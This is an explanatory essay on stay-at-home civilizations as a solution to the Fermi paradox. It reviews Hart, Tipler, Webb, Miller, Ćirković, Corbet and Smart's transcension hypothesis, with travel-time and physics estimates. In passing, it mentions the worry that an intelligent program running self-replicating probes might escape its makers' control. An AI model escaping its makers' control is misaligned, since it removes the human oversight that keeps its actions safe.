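# Stay-at-home civilizations as an answer to the Fermi paradox

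## The missing aliens and the Contemplation Hypothesis

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the reasons to expect many alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way has at least 200 billion stars, and many of them are much older than the Sun. If even a small fraction of them produced a technological species, some of those species arose millions or billions of years before ours.

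Many answers to the paradox deny that aliens exist, but others hold that they exist and lose interest in spreading. On this view, an advanced society turns to contemplation, art, pleasure, simulated worlds or ever denser computation. A stay-at-home civilization could spread to other stars but does not, because it prefers something it can have at home. The idea is attractive because it requires neither a catastrophe nor a biological fluke. However, the galaxy is very old and, relative to its age, quick to cross, so a single civilization with other tastes would have had time to fill it.

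Estimates of how many civilizations to expect rest largely on guesswork. The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made a fairly typical optimistic one in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973). He started with about 1% of stars having a planet fit for higher life, which gives 2 billion such planets in the galaxy. He then supposed that intelligence arises on all of them, that it began 5 billion years ago around the oldest stars, and that a technological phase lasts 100,000 years, a number he called "just a free guess". A habitable planet would spend one part in 50,000 of the available time in that phase, so the galaxy would have about 40,000 technological civilizations at any moment.

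The other half of the paradox is travel time, where the arithmetic is easier to check. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) starts from what Hart called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: space travel is infeasible (physical), the aliens chose not to come (sociological), they have not had time (temporal), or they came and did not stay. He rejected all four and concluded that humanity is probably the first civilization in the galaxy.

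To estimate the travel time, Hart imagined humans as the settlers. They send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Each colony later sends out its own expeditions, and the frontier expands as a sphere. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier moves at the same speed as the ships and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists wait about as long between voyages as a voyage takes, the crossing time roughly doubles.

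Travelling at a tenth of light speed is more practical than it sounds. Hart calculated that a ship would need about nine times its own weight in hydrogen to reach that speed and brake at the far end, if its fusion engine turned a third of the released energy into motion. A trip to Sirius would take 88 years. He thought that suspended animation, very long lifespans or ships built to carry several generations could each make such a long trip possible.

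The galaxy is much older than this, at about 10 billion years. Hart used 2 million years, a generous allowance for the crossing, as his unit of time, so the galaxy is 5,000 units old. If aliens exist but have not had time to reach us, then the first species willing and able to cross space took about 5,000 units to appear, and humanity appeared less than one unit later. Hart thought this was too much of a coincidence. His argument holds even if his estimate is far too low. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, put the time to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, and even 100 million years is only 1% of the galaxy's age.

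### Probes that copy themselves

Hart's settlers were mostly living beings in large ships. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization could instead send self-replicating probes, machines that travel to a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out the idea of a self-copying machine, and Tipler applied it to interstellar travel. In an interview with The Independent, he compared the probes' spread to that of "bacteria in a culture". If each probe makes two copies, 38 rounds of copying turn one machine into more than 200 billion.

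Travel therefore takes up the time, rather than copying, and the estimate depends on how fast the probes fly. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* credits Tipler with a range of 4 million to 300 million years, so his figure of about 4 million years is the fast end. To cross a disk some 100,000 light-years wide in that time, the probes would have to average one fortieth of light speed, including stops. At the slow end, they would average about 100 kilometres per second. Probes that cannot copy themselves would explore far more slowly. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) cites an earlier finding that eight probes with eight subprobes each would need 292 million years to explore about 4% of the galaxy.

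Replication also makes the project feasible for more civilizations. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that a civilization has to supply only the first generation of probes, because the energy and material for the rest are collected during the mission. Nobody has to leave home, so a stay-at-home answer to the paradox must explain why no one ever launched a probe, as well as why no one moved.

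Civilizations might also hold back from launching probes for reasons other than boredom. Tipler himself worried that a program intelligent enough to run such a probe might escape its makers' control. David Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites a suggestion by Carl Sagan and William Newman that some civilizations build machines to prey on the probes. The missing probes are also weaker evidence than the missing settlers, because a probe is easier to miss than a colony on Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that a probe of 1 to 10 metres could be in the asteroid belt today without anyone having noticed it.

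### Staying home by choice

Aliens could be out of sight for reasons other than a preference for staying home. Some civilizations may be unable to travel because the distances are too great or the journey requires too much energy, a possibility Hart addresses with his fuel calculation. Others may have destroyed themselves, perhaps in a nuclear war soon after discovering atomic energy.

Aliens might instead be hiding. Under the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, civilizations keep silent for fear that a stronger one will destroy them. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), John Ball proposed that aliens have set humanity aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Ball's aliens are still interested in expansion and could be almost everywhere, but they leave this one place alone.

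Limits on growth are the hardest explanation to distinguish from a preference for staying home. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that exponential expansion may be unsustainable: a civilization that attempts it uses up its resources and then either collapses or slows down. They point out that human populations such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari do not expand exponentially and are no less intelligent for it. Their slow-growing aliens may even be able to settle other stars but not have got far yet. Such a civilization is held back by how fast it can grow without ruining itself, whereas a stay-at-home civilization has the means to expand but uses them for something else. The first might well become the second, since people who have learned to live within limits may come to like it. The difference still matters, because a limit that comes from physics or ecology plausibly binds every civilization,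 while it is much less obvious why every civilization would share a preference for staying home.

### Contemplation and the Vegans

Hart gave the name "Contemplation Hypothesis" to the suggestion that extraterrestrials may not be like humans, and that most advanced civilizations may care mainly about spiritual contemplation and have no interest in exploring space. It was one of his three examples of sociological explanations, along with self-destruction and the zoo hypothesis. He developed it no further, except to add that aliens might care about art instead. Stephen Webb's later catalogue of solutions to the paradox includes many more pursuits that might occupy them.

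Von Hoerner had published the same idea two years earlier, listing a "change of interest" among his own answers. He expected the dominance of science and technology to be one stage in a long series. At some point a civilization would use technology only to maintain itself and put its main effort into activities that nobody can now predict. He added that this change might come before a civilization had learned to act across interstellar space, in which case it would never have had the choice that defines a stay-at-home civilization.

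The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a more elaborate version. Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), the English translation of a 1969 Soviet survey, describes Lem's view that expansion into space is a very brief period in a civilization's life. A society might give up expansion because it produces more scientific information than it can handle or grows too large to control. Lem's alternative was a "world within a world", an artificial environment whose laws its builders choose to suit the civilization inside.

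Hart replies that contemplation might be enough to explain why the inhabitants of Vega III, an invented planet, did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but that cultures change. By 599,000 BC the Vegans might care less about spiritual matters and more about space travel. If they did not, their descendants might by 598,000 BC, and so on through every later millennium.

Hart also allowed that the Vegans might never change, because their institutions might stay rigid for hundreds of thousands of years or their psychology might rule out any interest in space. He answered that this would not explain why the civilizations around Procyon, Sirius and Altair have also failed to come. So the Contemplation Hypothesis can explain Fact A only if it holds for every race of extraterrestrials, whatever its biology, psychology or politics, and at every stage of its history once it can travel between stars. Hart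 found this implausible and rejected the hypothesis as insufficient.

He applied the same test to every other sociological explanation. One or two civilizations may have died in nuclear wars, but he did not believe that all of 10,000 had. Even an explanation that held for 90% of civilizations would not be enough. Hart accepted that humanity's descendants might meet a few civilizations that never chose to travel, but he expected the number to be small, and possibly zero.

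The argument that civilizations will change their minds is weaker than it looks, because it treats a decision to stay home as reversible by each generation but a decision to expand as final. That is doubtful for living settlers. A front moving at a tenth of light speed advances 100 light-years in a millennium. To go further, the colonists must stay interested, and if cultures change as readily as Hart supposed, colonists can turn contemplative too. Hart could fairly answer that there would be many colonies by then, and any of them might carry on. Tipler's probes are a better answer because they don't depend on anyone staying interested. In his version of the argument, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains it, one civilization's decision to send them is enough.

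The step from the Vegans to everyone else has a different weakness. It assumes that whatever keeps one civilization at home does not affect the others, so it would fail if a common cause kept them all at home. Von Hoerner suggested one. He thought that technical intelligence necessarily leads to severe crises, including overpopulation and self-destruction, and that the survivors must be so stable and sober that they may have no desire left for any great enterprise. The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that whatever can be done will be done somewhere, given enough space and time, and von Hoerner granted that this had "a strong convincing power". He still sided with stability and changed interests, but called this a personal feeling. His paper gives reasons why a survivor might be cautious, but it does not show that every survivor would be, or would remain so for millions of years.

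Hart saw no prospect of a theory establishing that even most advanced species become contemplative, and the explanation works only if all of them do. The only technological species that can be studied is humanity, which has explored and settled every part of the globe it could. Hart acknowledged that this does not prove that aliens behave like humans. The lack of other examples also limits his own case, because nobody can tell from one young species how often civilizations change their minds in a thousand years, or whether they still do so after a million.

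His remaining objection is about method and is separate from his argument about the Vegans. Fact A is a physical fact, and Hart held that astronomers should explain it using known physical laws, in a way that observation or experiment can test. He argued that no one had suggested a way to test any of the sociological explanations, so accepting one would mean abandoning the scientific approach. If he was right, the lack of a test is a reason not to rely on the Contemplation Hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false.

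Hart probably overstated the complaint as well. Haqq-Misra and Baum consider most explanations of this sort falsifiable, though some of the tests may not be possible until humans explore other stars. A partial test was available even in 1975. Dyson had proposed searching in the infrared for the waste heat that a civilization must shed if it stays at home and uses most of its star's energy. Von Hoerner wrote that the dozen or so infrared stars then known all had natural explanations. That result is evidence only against civilizations that use a very large amount of energy, and contemplation may not need much.

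## Webb's catalogue: apathy, simulated worlds and pleasure

In *Where Is Everybody?*, a catalogue of proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox, the physicist Stephen Webb collected many pursuits besides contemplation and art that might keep a civilization at home. The 2002 edition has 50 entries, and the second edition, from 2015, has 75. Entries 19 and 20 of the second edition form a pair, "They Stay at Home..." and "...and Surf the Net". According to Huang's *The other side of the Fermi paradox*, they had the same titles in 2002, as numbers 14 and 15.

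In "They Stay at Home", Webb suggests that aliens with the technology to travel never get round to exploring space on a large scale, through a mixture of apathy, cost and better instruments, which let them study the cosmos from home. These aliens have no particular philosophy, and they aren't worried about growing too fast.

Webb draws his evidence for apathy from the Moon landings. His father woke him to watch the first one in July 1969. Gene Cernan, the last person to walk on the Moon, left in 1972, and when Webb revised the book four decades later, nobody had definite plans to return. By then humanity was no longer motivated to go back and could not readily have done so. A civilization that loses interest in space travel may therefore find it hard to start again.

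Ming China is Webb's example of a society that turned inward. In the early fifteenth century, China was probably the most technologically advanced country on Earth. The admiral Zheng He led seven voyages then, reaching India, the Persian Gulf and East Africa. His first fleet had 317 ships, including 60 "treasure ships" 400 feet long. After the deaths of Zheng He and the Xuande emperor, China gave up expansion and forbade foreign trade, for reasons historians still debate.

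Both examples show that a society able to explore can stop, but they cover very short periods. Webb pointed out that the Fermi paradox concerns thousands or millions of years, and he hoped that the gap in human spaceflight was only a pause. He saw some promise in space tourism, which began in 2001 when Dennis Tito paid $20 million for eight days in orbit, though he admitted that private companies had progressed slowly since. The Chinese example is also weak because Portuguese ships arrived in the Indian Ocean before the century was over, so China's withdrawal did not leave the ocean to the people already living around it.

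### Reasons to leave

Webb thought it unlikely that all civilizations stay at home, partly because living on one planet is dangerous. A large meteor could wipe out humanity as one wiped out the dinosaurs, and a supervolcano could bring down technological civilization. He compared people who find Earth's recent calm reassuring to a man who has jumped off a 30-storey building and passed 29 floors without incident. He made the same argument in the first edition, which Huang quotes as recommending expansion "to guard against the possibility of planetary disaster".

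However, this kind of insurance requires very little expansion. A colony on Mars or in an orbiting habitat would survive a meteor strike on Earth. Webb sees a universal logic only for establishing off-world colonies, which need not be around other stars. A civilization could protect itself against almost everything on his list without leaving its own planetary system. The main exception is the death of its star.

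Stars like the Sun burn steadily for about 10 billion years and then swell into red giants. The galaxy is about that old, so some civilizations may already have faced this problem. Webb cites a 1985 estimate by the astronomer Benjamin Zuckerman that if the galaxy contains between 10 and 100 long-lived civilizations, a dying star has almost certainly forced at least one of them to migrate. If it contains 100,000, such migrants should have colonized the whole galaxy. This is a better objection than Hart's objection about changeable Vegans because it doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, still cites Zuckerman in arguing that any long-lived civilization will have to travel between stars.

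But moving to another star may not be necessary. In *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020), Gertz notes that when a Sun-like star becomes a red giant, the zone where water can be liquid moves out to about 7 to 15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The inhabitants could settle on moons or asteroids there, or live in large ships. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković explains in *Against the Empire* (2008) that fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, while the gravitational field of the dead remnant holds at least ten times as much. A sufficiently capable civilization could use that energy after its star dies.

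Civilizations that moved only to escape dying stars would also leave most of the galaxy uncolonized. If 100,000 civilizations each moved once, they would occupy 100,000 new stars out of at least 200 billion. To colonize the rest, they would have to keep spreading after they were safe, and the death of their original star would give them no reason to do that.

Zuckerman and Hansen later proposed, in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022), that a civilization could wait for a smaller star to pass close by and then move to it. Waiting can shorten the journey by a factor of 100. The smaller star will last for 30 billion to more than 100 billion years, so the migrants would not have to move again for longer than the universe has existed. Even a civilization attached to its home could therefore have migrated once.

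### Simulations for willing users

Webb allowed that the idea of every civilization staying at home would be more plausible if they had a good reason to, and he offered one in "...and Surf the Net". He imagined a civilization that has finished its science. Its physicists have a theory of everything, its biologists know how life began, and its astronomers have a model of the universe that fits their observations. Interstellar travel is possible but too difficult, expensive or boring to bother with, while computers can produce simulated worlds that satisfy all the senses. The civilization has therefore lost one of the main motives for travel, curiosity about nature, and its people find the simulations more appealing.

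Webb argues that such worlds would need less computing power than a simulation meant to deceive the people inside it. He compares them to the planetarium hypothesis, the novelist Stephen Baxter's suggestion that humans live in a simulation that aliens designed to make the universe look empty. The people inside might build a particle accelerator, study how proteins fold or measure how a star's gravity bends light, and every result has to be consistent with the rest. The designers can't know in advance what anyone will test, so they must be ready to simulate physics in enormous detail. Webb thinks that fooling an advanced civilization in this way would take an impossible amount of computing power.

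Willing users are much easier to satisfy because they know that the world is artificial and have no wish to expose it, and their scientists have already done the experiments in the real universe. The designers need to supply only what the users see, hear and feel. A simulated walk on Mars needs a convincing landscape, but the designers don't have to calculate the behaviour of every atom in the rocks. Civilizations far less powerful than Baxter's could therefore build such a simulation.

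Webb calls a retreat into virtual reality "an uncomfortably plausible future for humankind". He guesses that a large fraction of people would prefer virtual reality if the technology were good enough, given how much time they already spend watching television. But he does not think this solves the Fermi paradox alone, because every species would have to choose it, which is also why Hart rejected contemplation as an answer. Even a civilization with nothing left to learn about physics could not work out another civilization's art, history or philosophy on its own. It would have to visit, send a probe or at least start a conversation, and Webb expects that some civilization would try.

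His guess about humans shows the difficulty, because it covers a large fraction of them rather than all. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, calls explanations that depend on many separate local causes "soft". Virtual reality is a soft explanation unless something makes it irresistible to every kind of intelligent being.

### Miller's Great Temptation

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposes that aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blow themselves up.

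Miller starts from the idea that natural selection favours whatever leads to survival and reproduction, but animals respond to cues that usually went with reproductive success in the past rather than pursuing it directly. People enjoy tasty food because it tended to keep their ancestors alive, and they are attracted to the kinds of partners who tended to produce healthy children.

Technology can provide the cue without the benefit. Soda is sweet but has none of the nutrition of fruit juice, pornography arouses people without giving them children, and watching a television comedy about friends takes less effort than having friends. Miller calls this "fitness-faking" technology. The imitation is usually easier to produce than the real thing, and this includes space travel, since filming *Star Wars* is easier than colonizing the galaxy.

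This argument applies more widely than Webb's because it doesn't rely on a peculiarity of humans. Any evolved mind would presumably follow such cues, and a species that could build starships could probably learn to fake them. Miller thinks the technology tends to improve faster than resistance to it can evolve. He calls the result the Great Temptation and expects most intelligent species to die out gradually as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children. If he is right, evolution is a common cause that affects every civilization.

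His evidence for this is thin. He contrasts the cars, aeroplanes and vacuum cleaners of around 1900 with the inventions of 2005, when the companies with the most patents were mostly electronics firms such as IBM and Sony. He also says that MIT graduates were applying to design computer games rather than rockets. Even if the trend was real, it was a shift in where some rich countries put their money and talent, and it doesn't show that a species would go extinct.

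Miller then undercut his own solution by arguing that some lineages may resist the Great Temptation better than others, because personality varies and is partly heritable. The more resistant lineages will have more children, and their descendants will evolve more self-control, more conscientiousness and a horror of virtual entertainment. Miller thought this was already happening. He expected the Earth to pass to "practical-minded breeders", and gave Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists as examples of people who understood the temptation.

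Selection of this sort could be quick by astronomical standards. Suppose only one person in a million resists at first, resisters have one and a half times as many children as everyone else, and the children take after their parents. Resisters would be the majority after about 35 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Real inheritance is less reliable, but Hart's fastest crossing of the galaxy takes 650,000 years, so the process could be hundreds of times slower and still finish within that time.

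The survivors would be hard-working, patient and devoted to raising children, which would seem to make them good settlers. Miller even imagines them meeting their counterparts from other planets and congratulating each other on having survived the Xbox. His solution works only for species that die out before resistance spreads, so it relies on extinction rather than on civilizations staying at home. The survivors might choose to limit their numbers, since Miller includes environmental stewardship among their values, but the same selection would then favour any group among them that preferred to have more children and find new places for them to live.

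### City-states instead of empires

Miller's survivors still have children and pass on their personalities, but Ćirković doubts that advanced civilizations will. He expects them to become postbiological, with members that are machines or minds running on machines. Such beings would have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect. If humans spread across the Earth for biological reasons, he argues, postbiological beings would not have those reasons to spread across the galaxy. He finds it odd that many futurists explain human behaviour by Darwinian evolution and then expect our postbiological descendants to keep the same goals.

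Ćirković contrasts two simplified models. An "empire-state" keeps expanding and uses the resources of an ever larger region. A "city-state" remains compact, mostly within its home planetary system, and focuses on using its resources more efficiently. As a civilization that cares about computation spreads out, signals between its parts take longer to arrive and are harder to keep free of noise. Beyond a certain size, growth therefore makes the whole system work less well.

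He has other objections to empires. Interstellar colonization is expensive, especially if someone already lives at the destination, and settlers would probably destroy any native life. A government could also turn the forces it built for conquest against its own citizens. These reasons for caution are not obviously strong enough to restrain every civilization.

Ćirković expects his city-states to watch the galaxy carefully, using large instruments and tiny probes, much as Greek city-states kept scouts and agents abroad. He rejects the picture of aliens "sitting home and surfing the net". This avoids Webb's objection that a civilization must look outwards to learn about its neighbours, but the probes must be small or discreet enough for us to have missed them.

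The weak point is the claim that postbiological minds would have no drive to expand. Webb doubts that becoming postbiological would remove all selection pressures. One reason to agree with him is that programs that make more copies of themselves will outnumber those that make fewer, whether or not they have genes. Unless something controls the copying, selection could restore the drive to acquire resources that Ćirković expects to disappear.

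His argument from history is also weak, and he admits that it is his weakest. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers against countless city-states. But a few expanding societies can occupy more territory than many that don't expand, and territory is what matters for the Fermi paradox. Greek city-states also expanded, founding colonies from Spain to the Black Sea.

Ćirković also argues that efficient civilizations would be hard to see, because stray light and radio signals are wasted energy. This is plausible for signals but less so for the waste heat that Dyson proposed to look for, since Ćirković's advanced civilizations use all the energy resources of their home systems. He regards the absence of visible empires as weak support for the city-state model, but we would expect the same absence if there were no aliens.

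### Boredom in a mundane galaxy

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the astronomer Robin Corbet makes a more modest proposal. He supposes that technology everywhere levels off above our own level but well short of building structures around whole stars. He also supposes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilizations at this level, and uses 100,000 as an illustration. His proposal involves neither postbiological minds nor simulated worlds.

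These civilizations could send out self-replicating probes, but Corbet thinks they would lose enthusiasm. Visiting thousands of similar red dwarfs would teach them little, and each new civilization they found would have much the same technology as the last. Like Tipler, he worries that the probes might become dangerous to their makers. Exploration would stop once this fear outweighed their declining interest in what the probes found.

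Corbet turns this into a simple model in which an explorer gives up after contacting N_ennui civilizations. He sets N_ennui at 100, which he admits is rather arbitrary. If civilizations are spread evenly, the share of the galaxy that each one explores is N_ennui divided by the total number of civilizations. With 100,000 civilizations, that is 0.1%. Probes advancing at a thousandth of the speed of light, including the time to copy themselves, would make the hundredth contact after about 1.85 million years, some 1,800 light-years from home. With 10,000 civilizations, each would explore 1% of the galaxy and reach the limit after about 5.7 million years.

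The technological plateau would apply to every civilization because it comes from the laws of physics, but boredom need not affect them all. Corbet says the weakest part of his argument may be that it requires enough civilizations to halt exploration, or none of them to want to send self-replicating probes. In a galaxy with fewer than 100 civilizations, no civilization would ever reach his threshold, and he expects civilizations to keep exploring large volumes of space if they are rare.

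Even in a crowded galaxy, boredom does not explain why we see no probes here. If each of the 100,000 civilizations explored 0.1% of the galaxy, an average star would lie inside about 100 of the explored regions. Corbet expects neighbouring regions to overlap, and civilizations that already know of each other may not bother to explore separately. But even if only one civilization in each region sent probes, a thousand such regions would cover the galaxy.

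Corbet has other explanations for the silence. Civilizations might pick up each other's stray radio signals before they build any probes, and he expects robotic exploration to be unusual if they do. He also thinks Earth would be a dull destination, with ordinary life and technology below the plateau. That might explain why nobody stayed, but a probe could still have passed through and left something behind. Corbet accepts that finding an alien artifact in the solar system would disprove his hypothesis, which is a problem if the kind of exploration he models would bring probes to most stars.

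## Smart's transcension hypothesis

Virtual reality and boredom fail as general answers to the Fermi paradox because some civilizations could resist them. The futurist John Smart proposed a process that might be unavoidable. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he argued that all sufficiently advanced civilizations develop towards "inner space", where computation becomes ever denser and more efficient, and that they end in something like a black hole. He calls this process transcension and holds that civilizations don't choose it.

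### Denser computation

Smart begins with a trend he calls STEM compression, in which each unit of computation needs less space, time, energy and matter. Webb, who made the hypothesis entry 48 of his second edition, illustrates the trend with human settlement. People once lived as scattered hunter-gatherers, but by 2010 most lived in cities, which seem to produce more wealth and innovation per person than the countryside. Companies handle information in even less space. Smart expects postbiological minds to continue the trend. In a reply to a reader of his 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, he estimated that machines can learn at least seven million times faster than brains because their signals are electronic rather than electrochemical.

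There is plenty of room to shrink. The Planck length, the smallest scale that quantum physics defines, is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. That is 35 powers of ten below the human scale, while the observable universe is only 26 above it. A computer that keeps packing more matter and energy into less space will eventually become a black hole, from which not even light escapes. This happens to any mass squeezed inside its Schwarzschild radius, r_s, which is about 9 millimetres for the Earth.

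But the trend concerns efficiency, and a civilization that shrinks its processors may still use more starlight in total to run them. Humans have likewise built denser cities but also more of them, on every habitable continent. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) notes that people keep finding new uses for ever more efficient computers. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) points out that engineers are already developing data centres for orbit, where sunlight is uninterrupted and heat can radiate into a cold sky.

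### What a black hole offers

The philosopher Clément Vidal, who founded a research community with Smart in 2008, also thinks that black holes attract intelligence. He ranks civilizations by how much energy they control and by how small a thing they can manipulate. A civilization that controlled the power of a star and could manipulate spacetime could use black holes. Matter falling towards a black hole releases energy far more efficiently than fusion in stars does. The black hole's gravity also bends light, so it could serve as the lens of a very powerful telescope.

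Vidal suggested looking for such civilizations in X-ray binaries, where a dense object pulls gas off a companion star. He admits that natural explanations are more reasonable. Webb says he would reconsider the idea if astronomers found a black hole as light as the Sun, because dead stars collapse into black holes only above about three times the Sun's mass.

Smart's own favourite attraction is time. Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so the outside universe appears to run fast to anyone there. For an observer hovering at radius r outside a non-rotating hole, it speeds up by a factor of

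1/√(1 − r_s/r)

Far from the black hole, this is almost exactly 1, and it grows without limit as r approaches r_s. Smart imagines a civilization that has learned everything it can locally and wants news from elsewhere. If it hovers close enough, it receives billions of years of news in what feels like a short time. He also expects the galaxy's black holes to merge over that time and bring their civilizations together. This is his answer to the problem of curiosity, which Webb thought would tempt some civilization out of its simulated worlds.

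Suppose the civilization wants a time-dilation factor of one million near a black hole of ten solar masses, for which r_s is about 30 kilometres. It must hover at a radius about 30 nanometres larger than r_s. Space is so stretched there that a ruler would measure about 6 centimetres down to the event horizon. The civilization would have to withstand an acceleration of roughly 10¹⁸ m/s², or about 10¹⁷ times the Earth's gravity. Light would also gain energy by a factor of a million on the way down, so visible starlight would arrive as gamma rays.

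A larger black hole would reduce the strain, but not by enough. Hovering near the one at the centre of the Milky Way, which has about 4 million solar masses, with the same time dilation factor would still mean withstanding about 400 billion times the Earth's gravity. A civilization in orbit would not feel this force, but the closest stable orbit around a non-rotating hole gives a time dilation factor of only 1.4. Rapidly spinning holes allow higher factors. Going inside would not help, because anything that crossed the horizon of the ten-solar-mass hole would reach the centre in less than a fifth of a millisecond by its own clock.

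Smart's timetable requires more time dilation than this example. As Webb describes it, a few hundred years would pass for the civilization while hundreds of billions passed outside, so time would have to slow by a factor of about a billion. Smart calls the destination "black-hole-like", so he may not mean an actual black hole. But the argument about time depends on getting very close to a real horizon, so it doesn't work if the destination is merely dense.

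Heat is another difficulty. Curtis and colleagues report on a workshop about minds that would run on the light from gas falling into supermassive black holes. Around a black hole of a million solar masses that is swallowing gas at its maximum rate, a computer would have to stay about three light-years away to be as cool as 300 K (27°C). Messages between its parts could take years, so it might work as a loose federation rather than as one mind. A quiet black hole like the Milky Way's would allow a much closer orbit, but only because it gives off so little energy. A civilization that wants a lot of power from a black hole therefore has to spread out rather than compress itself as Smart predicts.

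### Silence before transcension

According to Webb, Smart has estimated that the galaxy could contain as many as 2.25 billion advanced civilizations. He therefore has to explain why we don't notice any of them on their way to transcension. One reason he gives is that they transcend quickly. He thinks humanity might do so in about 600 years. If another civilization at exactly our stage lived 100 light-years away, the two could exchange messages only three times before both disappeared.

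This explains the lack of conversations better than the lack of signals. If the 2.25 billion civilizations arose at a steady rate over 10 billion years and each transmitted for 600 years, about 135 would be transmitting at any moment. Signals keep travelling after their senders have gone, so signals from about 135 civilizations would also be passing the Earth at any moment, though most would be very faint after travelling thousands of light-years.

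Smart's other reason is moral. He argues that advanced civilizations would come to regard broadcasting as wrong, because a one-way message or probe would make the civilizations that received it more alike, and they would then have less to teach each other when they finally merged. Webb calls this a variant of the zoo hypothesis. If every civilization obeyed a rule against broadcasting, that would also explain why none has sent Tipler's self-replicating probes.

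Smart also has a broader reason to expect such restraint. He believes that networks of minds become more ethical and self-constrained as they grow more complex, though he concedes that little science today can prove or disprove this. The same essay contains a good counterexample. Starting in 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars without asking permission. Smart could answer that humanity is still immature, but his rule has to hold for young civilizations too, since in his hypothesis the old ones have already left.

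His predictions are more useful because they give astronomers a way to test the hypothesis, which Hart complained was missing from explanations of this kind. Smart expects each civilization's radio leakage to stop as it approaches transcension, and signs of life to disappear from its planet's atmosphere. The oldest civilizations should be in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, so astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life there than further out. Webb adds that the emptied region should have a well-defined edge that moves outwards over time, and that the Earth should be close to this edge.

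A gap in signs of life in the inner galaxy would be hard to interpret, because supernovae and other violent events are more common there and might have killed life or prevented it from starting. The gap might also be too small to see. Planets with only microbes do not transcend, so most living planets would keep their signs of life unless a large share of them produced civilizations.

### The embryo and the failures

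Webb counted 66 uses of "if", 6 of "assume" and 3 of "presumably" in Smart's ten pages. The count is partly a joke, but an argument does weaken with each step it depends on. If six independent steps each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be only about 12%. Webb's more serious objection is that the hypothesis requires every part of every civilization to develop in the same way, in neighbouring galaxies as well as in ours.

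Smart replies that civilizations resisting transcension are developmental failures, which are "statistically very rare" late in the life cycle of any developing system. He takes the idea from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how organisms grow and how the process of growth evolved. Evolution is largely unpredictable, while development has predictable results. Fly embryos become flies, and genetically identical twins grow up to look alike. Smart thinks the universe has both kinds of process and that transcension is one of the predictable ones.

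Embryos develop reliably because, over very many generations, organisms whose embryos went wrong left fewer descendants, and the instructions that worked were passed on. For the universe to have become reliable in the same way, universes would have to reproduce and inherit traits from their parents, and those whose civilizations transcend would have to leave more offspring. Smart acknowledges the first requirement by making his argument conditional on the universe being "a replicating system" within a larger multiverse. He adds that several cosmologists believe it is one, but no one has observed a second universe. Even if black holes produce new universes, collapsing stars form black holes without any action by civilizations. Selection might therefore favour universes with many such stars and have no effect on what civilizations do.

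Smart also gives the example of two stars of the same type, which develop alike because of physics, not ancestry. If someone could derive transcension from physical law, as astronomers calculate the life of a star, the hypothesis would not depend on whether universes reproduce. Smart expects future physics to describe the process, but no one has derived it yet. Without such a derivation or evidence that universes reproduce, his claim that failures are rare is an assumption.

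Even if we accept the analogy, it raises problems for the hypothesis. A reader suggested in the comments under the essay that development looks reliable because embryos with serious defects die early and nobody counts them. Smart replied that he was describing how an organism's odds improve with age, and agreed that an early embryo's survival is very uncertain. But a civilization can presumably build starships well before it transcends, and it would need to go wrong only once in that time. Unlike a failed embryo, which dies, it would still be in ordinary space with its starships. Cancer is a closer parallel, because cancerous cells stop following the body's plan and multiply, and cancer becomes more common late in life.

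### The cold rim of the galaxy

Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury also assumed that advanced civilizations become postbiological and care mainly about computation, but in their migration hypothesis, these civilizations move to the cold outer edge of the galaxy.

Ćirković and Bradbury argue that civilizations would move outwards through the galaxy because computers can use less energy where it is colder. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k_B × T × ln 2 of energy, where T is the computer's absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A computer at 10 K can therefore erase thirty times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Refrigeration doesn't help, because it uses up the energy it saves. The lowest useful temperature is therefore 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, which is the faint radiation left over from the Big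 Bang. Starlight keeps the inner galaxy warmer than this. In their view, we don't see these civilizations because our neighbourhood is too warm for them.

However, a civilization can find nearly the same cold at home. Garrett calculates that an object 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth settles at 28 K, and one 550 times as far at 12 K. In the galaxy's disk, starlight keeps objects far from any star at about 3.5 to 4 K. Cooling from room temperature to 4 K makes computation about 75 times as efficient, and cooling further to 2.7 K adds less than 50% to that efficiency. For most civilizations that would be a small gain for crossing thousands of light-years, so the thermodynamic argument supports staying at home better than migration.

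Ćirković and a different group of co-authors suggested that civilizations might sleep until the universe is colder and each joule allows more computation. Garrett notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed this in 2019, arguing that a civilization can get rid of its waste entropy just as efficiently now.

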